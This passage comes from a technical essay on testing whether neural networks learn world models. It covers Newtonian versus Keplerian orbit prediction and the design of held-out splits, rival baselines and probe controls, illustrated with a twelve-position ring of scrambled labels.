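2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 move sequences labelled in this way.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

"Right, stay" and "stay, right" end at the same position, so a network that extrapolates from the position should always give them the same label. It should give "right, stay" and "right, right" the same label only about half the time, because they end at different positions, which have independent labels. A transformer and an LSTM had both predicted a legal next move every time. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and the LSTM scored 0.78, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

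For orbits, each new task was to predict a weighted sum of the planet's relative position, its relative velocity and the masses. If the network relied on these quantities, its predictions should be similar for similar states, but they often weren't. Networks that scored better on the Othello version of the probe also tended to learn new tasks about the board more accurately, which is some evidence that the method measures something useful.

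A poor result might still mean that the network lacks the state, or that it represents the state in a form that fine-tuning on 100 examples does not readily use. The taxi network, for example, produced many inconsistent routes even though it encoded individual intersections accurately.

### The nonsensical law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and star and $r$ is the distance between them. They gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points.

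A larger experiment used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's force predictions for five samples of simulated solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The search recovered Newton's law for all five samples when the predictions came instead from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

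They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe predictions from the same fine-tuned network. If those predictions contain large errors that no short formula can describe, the search may return a different poor approximation each time. The formulas are therefore good evidence that the network did not predict Newtonian forces, but weak evidence that it contained several laws. The reconstructed Manhattan map has a similar problem.

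Another complication is that the force depends on the planet's mass, while its orbit hardly does. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but accelerating that planet by the same amount takes more force, and the two effects cancel. The simulated planets also did not affect one another. Even a network that had perfectly learned how planets move would therefore usually be unable to infer their masses from their positions.

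Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in three ways. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger experiment, they included two correct force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both reveals much more about the masses. The results were still poor, so missing information about mass probably does not explain the failure.

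### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, proposed a different explanation. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so before training, neighbouring intervals were no more alike than distant ones. After training, a linear readout of the coordinates from the network's codes for these symbols explained only 86% of the variation. Points on a circular orbit became a blurred cloud, which would make the distance to the star hard to calculate.

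They made three changes in a simpler setting, with one planet orbiting a star of fixed mass. First, they gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs. This made long predictions unstable, because each small error affected the next step. Second, they added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used intervals.

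The third change was to limit how many past positions the network received. They used linear probes to look for two kinds of variable. One was the force on the planet. The other was the geometry of its orbit, such as the ellipse's length and width. These are the approximate shares of variation that the probes explained:

| Positions in the input | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
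| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network given a short input learns a Newtonian model, which calculates forces, while a network given a long input learns a Keplerian one, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. The network with the longer input predicted future positions more accurately, which makes sense because fitting a curve to 100 positions reduces the effect of errors in any one of them.

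The result for two positions is less surprising than it first appears. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{\text{next position} - 2 \times \text{current position} + \text{previous position}}{\Delta t^2}$$

A network that correctly predicts the next position from the last two has come close to calculating the acceleration, which in this setting is also the force per unit of mass. A probe could find the acceleration in any accurate network of this kind, whether or not the network calculates it as a separate step.

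Two positions are enough here only because every star has the same mass. They give the planet's position and velocity, but a third is needed to show how strongly the star pulls. In the original data, the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten, so the short input would have to be slightly longer. The two kinds of model have not been compared on that data.

Liu and colleagues also did not edit the activations to test whether the network used either set of variables. Researchers could do this without new orbits, for example by changing the ellipse's orientation in the activations and checking whether the predicted path turned by the same angle.

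These results show that accurate prediction without a clear representation of force can come from a coherent model of another kind, and that a probe for only one model can miss the other. They do not show that Vafa and colleagues' network fitted ellipses, because it represented position much more poorly than Liu and colleagues' network and was trained differently.

### New data that would separate the two models

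When a single planet orbits a star without disturbance, Newton's law of gravity implies an elliptical orbit. A perfect ellipse model, which includes the rule for how fast the planet moves along each part of the curve, predicts the same position as Newton's law at every moment. Withholding large orbits, narrow ellipses or particular starting points therefore cannot distinguish the two models, since both are right in every withheld case. A trained network might do badly on some of these cases, but that would show only that it had learned one of the models imperfectly.

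A push in the middle of an orbit could separate the models. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at distance 1 from the star with speed 1, in units where the strength of the star's gravity is also 1. A brief push in its direction of travel raises its speed to 1.2. The planet now follows an ellipse that takes it out to a distance of 2.57 after 7.5 units of time:

| Prediction method | Distance after 7.5 time units |
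|---|---|
| Continue the original circle | 1.00 |
| Compute the force from the current position and velocity | 2.57 |
| Discard the earlier positions and fit a new ellipse | 2.57 |

A network that fits one ellipse to its whole input would also predict incorrectly, because no single ellipse passes through the positions before and after the push. But a network that detects the change and fits a new ellipse would pass the test. A single push therefore distinguishes computing forces from fitting one ellipse to the whole history, but not from fitting a new ellipse after the push.

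The correct answer is determined if the planet's future depends only on its current position and velocity. The new orbit in this example is within the range of shapes and sizes that Liu and colleagues used in training. Only the earlier history is unusual, so the test would separate a new kind of motion from an unfamiliar speed or distance. Testing should start once the input contains two positions from the new orbit. If a network receives only two positions, its input would then contain no trace of the push, so its success would be less informative than that of a network with a long input.

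*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) examines how the predictions of video models respond to forces. The pretrained models it tested learned to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees.

Adding a second star would be a stronger test, because the planet's path would generally no longer be an ellipse. A newly fitted curve would predict the path only briefly, while the force model could add both stars' pulls at each step. Liu makes a similar point about chaotic motion, where extending a simple curve fails but Newton's laws still apply.

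However, orbits around a single star do not determine what effect a second star would have. Vafa and colleagues' data would even be misleading if the second body were a heavy planet, because their simulated planets never affected one another. A network could reasonably have learned that only the central star exerts a pull.

A fair version would include second stars in training but withhold some combinations of mass and distance. Each mass and each distance would still appear in other combinations, and the test orbits would need to stay within the training range of positions and speeds. The training data would then determine how the two pulls combine, if the same rule applies to all stars. Training on these systems would also discourage ellipse fitting. Success would therefore show that a network can learn to compute forces from such data, but not that the original network had done so. The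 designer would still need an interpolation baseline, since a smooth force can be easy to estimate from nearby training cases.

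## How to build a split that separates the two explanations

Like the test with a second star, most of the experiments so far had trouble meeting both requirements at once. Here they are side by side:

| Experiment | What training lacked | Interpolation this excludes | Was the answer determined? | Result | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Nothing, but the test drew puzzles with other frequencies | Shortcuts that work less well at the new frequencies | Yes | 95.5% fell to 57.3% | Balancing had missed a second shortcut |
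| SCAN "jump" | "Jump" combined with other words | Copying the most similar command | Only if all verbs combine alike | 0.08% | Above 99% after training shuffled the verbs' meanings |
| COGS structures | Deeper nesting, described subjects | Filling known templates | No | Near 0% | Longer training examples raised the nesting scores |
| CFQ | Combinations of grammar rules | Not tested | Probably | 15–19% | On other datasets, similar local structures predicted difficulty better |
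| Addition square | A block of number pairs | Copying a nearby sum | Yes, if each number contributes separately | Errors in the middle | Built-in sines and cosines filled the gap |
| Random lookup tables | Some table entries | Fragment swapping | No | Chance (2%) | – |
| Two-step facts | All combinations of reserved facts | Fragment swapping, if the second fact is reserved | Yes, if a fact holds wherever it is used | 0% | Looped networks reached 84% |
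| XOR automaton | One of eight rule entries | Similarity between the cells | Yes, from two steps on | 47 of 60 longer runs succeeded | – |
| Othello | Games that open with C5 | Recall of training games | Yes, if every game has the same rules | 0.02% illegal moves | Networks seem to use many local rules |
| Chess | Too many pieces of one type | Probably copying from similar boards | Yes, if numbers don't affect how pieces move | 97.2% legal moves | Opponents provoked illegal moves from smaller networks |
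| Manhattan | Pairs of origin and destination | Recall of whole trips | Yes, from other trips on the same streets | 96–99% valid routes, many failures after detours | One network did contain a map |
| Moving balls | Speeds beyond the range or inside a gap | Copying the nearest speed | Yes, if one law holds at all speeds | Error of 0.012 in range, 0.427 beyond it | Another architecture extrapolated well |
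| Planetary orbits | Random solar systems, then a new task | None | Partly, since orbits barely reveal a planet's mass | Accurate orbits, wrong forces | Networks can also predict orbits by fitting ellipses |

These scores are not comparable as measures of difficulty, because a learner could have done better than 0.08% on "jump" but not better than 2% on the missing lookup entries.

The tasks also differ in what the network must do. Each logic puzzle contains everything needed to answer it. In the addition square, the network must apply a rule to new inputs after seeing it applied to others, whereas the XOR automaton hides part of the rule itself. In Othello and Manhattan, the network must also track a state that it never receives, so it can fail by tracking the state incorrectly even if it knows the rules.

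The XOR automaton is the only case where the researcher both proved that a named rival fails and showed by computation that the answer is determined. A much smaller task shows how to do both.

### A ring with scrambled labels

Twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, form a ring. A walker moves +1, +3 or −2, and 0 follows 11. The network never sees the position numbers, only these randomly scrambled labels:

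| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 7 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The model receives the current label and a move, predicts the next label, then receives the correct answer and the next move. It is trained on 80,000 random walks of up to 20 moves.

A table with 36 entries would score 100% on a random split, because there are only 12 × 3 = 36 transitions and each would appear in training tens of thousands of times. This is true even though nearly every long test walk would be new, since there are about 42 billion possible walks of 20 moves. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) calls a random split of transitions an "interpolation split".

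Suppose the designer now withholds "+3 from position 5" from every training walk. The right answer is position 8, which has label 1, so the network has to answer 1 when it reads label 9 and +3. The designer should score this transition separately, because it makes up only one move in 36 in ordinary test walks, and a network that got only this transition wrong would still score about 97%.

### Naming the rival and running it

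A rival predictor is any simple method that might pass the test without knowing the rule. These are the answers that four of them give:

| Rival predictor | Labels in order (correct answer 8) | Labels scrambled (correct answer 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the +3 answers for the next lower and next higher label | 8 | 9.5 |
| Copy the +3 answer for the next lower label | 7 | 10 |
| Answer as if the move were +1 | 6 | 4 |
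| Answer as if the move were −2 | 3 | 5 |

All four rivals fail when the labels are scrambled. If the labels were in order, averaging would pass, because +3 leads from 4 to 7 and from 6 to 9.

The last two rivals matter because networks make this mistake in practice. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) is the closest published match to the ring. Detkov and Thomson built worlds of 1,024 states with arbitrary labels, withheld 10% of one action's transitions, and trained several types of network on the rest. Under their standard training, 64% of the wrong answers were the correct answers for a different action from the same state.

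A designer should run a baseline for the rival explanation on the actual split. In one experiment, a simulated agent moved through a room, and a network had to predict what the agent would see next. The network was right about half the time on withheld moves, but a baseline that shifted the current picture sideways and chose the closest match from the dataset scored 41% to 44%. When arbitrary labels replaced the pictures, the network's score fell to 0%, so its earlier accuracy may not reflect even a partial understanding of the room's layout.

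### Checking that the answer is determined

Three +1 moves from position 5 go through positions 6 and 7 to position 8. In labels, they go from 9 through 4 and 11 to 1. All three transitions are in the training data. They therefore determine the answer if +3 equals three +1 moves everywhere, as it does at the 11 other positions, but not if any transition table is allowed.

There is a trap, though. No two positions lead to the same place by the same move, so the 11 visible +3 moves use up every destination except position 8. A learner could find the answer by elimination, without knowing anything about +1. Withholding +3 from positions 1, 5 and 9 closes off this route:

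| Candidate rules | Possible answers for position 5, one move withheld | Possible answers for position 5, three moves withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any transition table | 12 | 12 |
| Each move reaches every position exactly once | 1 | 3 |
| +3 equals three +1 moves everywhere | 1 | 1 |

A program can fill in such a table by trying every possible answer and keeping those that fit the visible data and the candidate rules. Detkov and Thomson ran this kind of check for each transition they withheld.

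They also searched for rules they had not intended. Their program compared short sequences of actions and rejected any world in which two sequences had the same effect by accident. The ring would fail this check because, for example, +1 then +3 always ends in the same place as +3 then +1. This rule also determines the answer. From 5, +1 then +3 leads to 9, so +3 alone must lead to the position one step before 9. A network that passes may have used either this rule or the intended one, so passing does not show that it learned +3 as three +1 moves.

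A ring of 12 positions is easy to check by hand but too small for a real experiment. With three moves withheld, the training data contains only nine cases in which +3 equals three +1 moves, so a model could fail because it saw too few examples. Detkov and Thomson found that accuracy rose with the number of visible examples of a rule. A ring of 1,200 positions with 120 withheld moves would leave 1,080 such cases.

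### Keeping everything else familiar

Every label and move should appear often in training, in many combinations. Suppose the walker on the ring always moved +1 from even positions and +3 from odd ones. A network could then ignore the move and still predict every training step correctly. Choosing each move at random, regardless of position, prevents this. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes the same problem in models that predict the effects of actions, and recommends testing familiar actions in familiar states where the training policy did not choose them.

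Discarding every walk that contains a withheld move would make long walks rare in training. With three moves withheld, it would remove about 37% of 5-move walks and 85% of 20-move walks. A failure on long test walks could then be due to their length.

It is better to redraw the move whenever the generator picks a withheld one. This keeps sequence lengths unchanged, although the other two moves from positions 1, 5 and 9 become more common. Each test should end with the withheld move, after a number of moves that is common in training.

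### Repeating the test

A network trained on the small ring is tested on only three different withheld questions. If it assigned the three unused destinations to them at random, it would get one right on average, and all three right one time in six. On the ring of 1,200, the same guessing would also get one right on average, but out of 120.

One training run is not enough, even with many questions, because other runs may fail, as they did with the XOR automaton. The designer should use several seeds, a new scramble for each, and different withheld positions.

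A useful control is to put the withheld case back into training. If the network still fails, we can conclude little about generalization from the original failure. Gray ran a similar control with Rule D, one of the automaton's more complicated rules. When training hid the chosen entries only at the first step and showed them directly at later steps, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 99.3%.

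The designer also has to decide when to stop training without looking at the test results. One way is to choose the number of steps using a separate set of scrambled rings and then keep it fixed. The number should not be too small, since Detkov and Thomson's transformers fitted the visible transitions of one world after 1,200 steps but took 16,000 to get half of the withheld ones right.

If a network fails, the same data is worth presenting in another format. Detkov and Thomson trained networks on the same two-move paths in two formats. In worlds with three kinds of rule, networks got under 1% of withheld transitions right when the input showed the state between the two moves, but averaged 96% when the input left that state out.

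The ring suggests why. A network given "9, +1, 4, +1" can store each pair as a separate table entry. A network given "9, +1, +1" has to represent the result of the first move in a form that the second move can use, which encourages it to represent position 6 the same way however it got there. The data determined the answer in both formats, so missing evidence does not explain the failures in the first format.

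### Distance from training

A single average doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as cases move away from the training data. The right measure of distance depends on the task. For fragment swapping, Chang and colleagues used the number of shared contexts that supported each swap. For rules like those of the ring, Detkov and Thomson used proof depth, the number of rounds of inference needed to reach the answer.

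Suppose "+1 from position 6" is withheld as well. This leaves a gap in the middle of the three +1 moves from position 5. The learner can fill it from the training data, where +3 leads from 4 to 7 and two +1 moves lead from 4 to 6, so +1 from 6 must lead to 7. The learner has to infer this step before it can work out +3 from 5, which puts the answer at depth two if the only rule allowed is that +3 equals three +1 moves. In Detkov and Thomson's experiments, accuracy was 95% at depth one and 49% at depth two, a gap that a test set made up mostly of depth-one cases would have hidden.

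Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, measured distance from the training set by counting changed features. Their networks moved coloured shapes on a grid. Shape, colour and direction each had two values, giving eight combinations. Four were in the training set, three differed from the nearest training combination in one feature, and one differed in two. An ordinary transformer produced about 40% of the images correctly at distance one and none at distance two.

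A network designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels scored 100% at both distances. However, its final layer lacked the separate, reusable features the researchers had expected, and it failed on a similar task in which shapes rotated. They conclude that a good score on new combinations is not enough to show that a network has learned the parts and how they combine.

The ring has the same limitation. A network might learn from the +1 moves which labels are neighbours, arrange them in a circle, and then work out the +3 answer for position 5 by averaging the +3 answers for the positions on either side. This gives the right answer, but it is still interpolation, using a learned measure of similarity. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out how it passed.

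### A separate split for the probe

Suppose a network receives only the starting label and the moves, not the current position. One could train a linear probe to predict that position from the activations as a point on a clock face.

A probe tested on a random sample of walks may score perfectly even if the network doesn't represent the positions as a circle. The network might store 12 unrelated codes, one for each position, and the probe could learn separately where each code belongs, so that the circle exists only in the probe. To rule this out, the researcher can train the probe on some positions and see where it places the others. If the codes are unrelated, the probe has no basis for placing a position it wasn't trained on.

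Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, faced this problem on a larger scale. They trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of real places from Llama-2 models' activations on the places' names. They worried that a model might store only the country of each place, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. So they withheld one country at a time when training the probe.

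Gurnee and Tegmark measure the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. A random guess scores 0.5. For the largest model, withholding a country from the probe's training data raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Withholding a borough of New York City raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. The probes usually placed a withheld country in the right direction but not the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the models represent location.

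*How High Is 0.6?* later tested how far spelling alone could explain the original scores. Short letter sequences from the names explained 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, compared with 91% for the largest model's probe. For New York, the figures were 33% and 36%. The evidence for a world map therefore remains fairly strong, but most of the New York result could come from borough names and street numbers.

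A probe can also interpolate between neighbouring moments in one sequence. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave language models long sequences from generators with hidden states. Their probes read how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. These probabilities change slowly, so a random split puts test points between nearly identical training points. The researchers compared three splits:

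| Probe split | Median over all models and generators | Qwen3.5-9B on one slowly changing generator |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.986 | 0.88 |
| Early block for training, later block for testing | 0.970 | 0.64 |
| Separate sequences | 0.976 | 0.74 |

The scores are R², the share of variation that the probe explains. In most cases the random split made little difference, but on the slow generator it hid a large drop in R². Part of this drop may come from the probe's training data, because a short stretch of a slow sequence covers only some of the possible states. Like the main split, a probe split is fair only if its training data contain enough information.

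Leakage can even lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split broke up the pairs, a probe's accuracy was 24.4%, well below chance, because each test item closely resembled a training item with the other label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

For the ring, each walk should go entirely into either the probe's training set or its test set. The training set should also exclude the withheld +3 moves, because a probe trained on them can learn to label whatever internal state follows "+3 from position 5" as position 8. Excluding them lets the probe test whether the network reaches its usual code for position 8.

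### Controls for the probe

*Excess Separability* (2026) calls for two controls: a probe trained on randomised labels, and the strongest classifier that uses only surface features of the data. The second is close to Li and colleagues' condition for calling a world model "learned".

*How High Is 0.6?* turns the surface baseline into a scale. The floor is the score that simple inputs allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

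$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

This matters when researchers compare familiar and unfamiliar data. In one experiment, the new inputs contained less information about the target than the old ones, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looked like a failure of the network, but the probe had covered 78% of the distance to the ceiling on the old data and 82% on the new. In the ring, the ceiling is always 1 because the starting label and the moves determine the position.

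Training a probe on randomised labels shows how much it can learn by itself. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. This preserves any tendency for certain labels to come early or late, but breaks their connection with the input. On a task of tracking nested brackets, the probe trained on these labels scored about 24%, no better than guessing from the position in the sequence, while the probe trained on the real labels scored 100%.

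The shuffled-label control does not detect leakage between neighbouring moments if the researcher shuffles each moment's label separately. Neighbouring labels are then unrelated, so a probe that only interpolates between neighbours fails on the control but still succeeds on the real labels. Balcells and colleagues' control scored extremely low even with the random split, so they needed the other two splits to measure the leakage.

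An untrained copy of the network is a further control. In the ring, its activations still contain information about the starting label and the moves, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from them. Training can therefore explain only how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the untrained one.

Researchers can also train a network on shuffled data, as a 2026 study of small transformers did in seven domains, including flight records. The researcher replaced activations with those from another point in the data and measured how far the predictions shifted to match that point. The effect was 0.47 after training on real flights and 0.31 after training on flights with their records shuffled, so much of it did not depend on the network learning how a flight develops. The effect disappeared when the shuffling mixed records from different flights.

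### Predictions registered before training

The same study tested the idea that a network stores a feature only if it needs that feature to predict what comes next. The researcher published numerical predictions for two domains before training the networks, and a prediction failed in each.

The first test used paths through mazes. The next step depends only on the current cell and the goal, so the network should not need to remember where the path began. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, but it scored 0.152 higher.

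The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow networks to carry forward information taken directly from the input, and tested it on a web server's logs. As predicted, a probe could recover the size of the first request. The hypothesis also predicted that a probe could not recover the running count of large responses, which the network would have had to compute. But the probe's advantage over the untrained network was 0.29, and 0.22 after a control for position in the log. That control was not part of the registered plan, but it made the prediction's failure look smaller.

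These results do not show that networks store everything. The 0.10 threshold and the claim that the networks did not need these features were both judgements. But a difference of 0.152 is small, so without a published threshold it would have been easy to count the maze result as a success.

For the ring, the registered plan should list the withheld moves, the rivals and their answers, the rule that determines the right answer, and the number of runs and training steps. It should also state what each result would mean. For example, answers that match the +1 or −2 rival would count as copying from another move. Wrong answers with no pattern would count as a failure to generalise only if the same network succeeds when the withheld moves are included in training.
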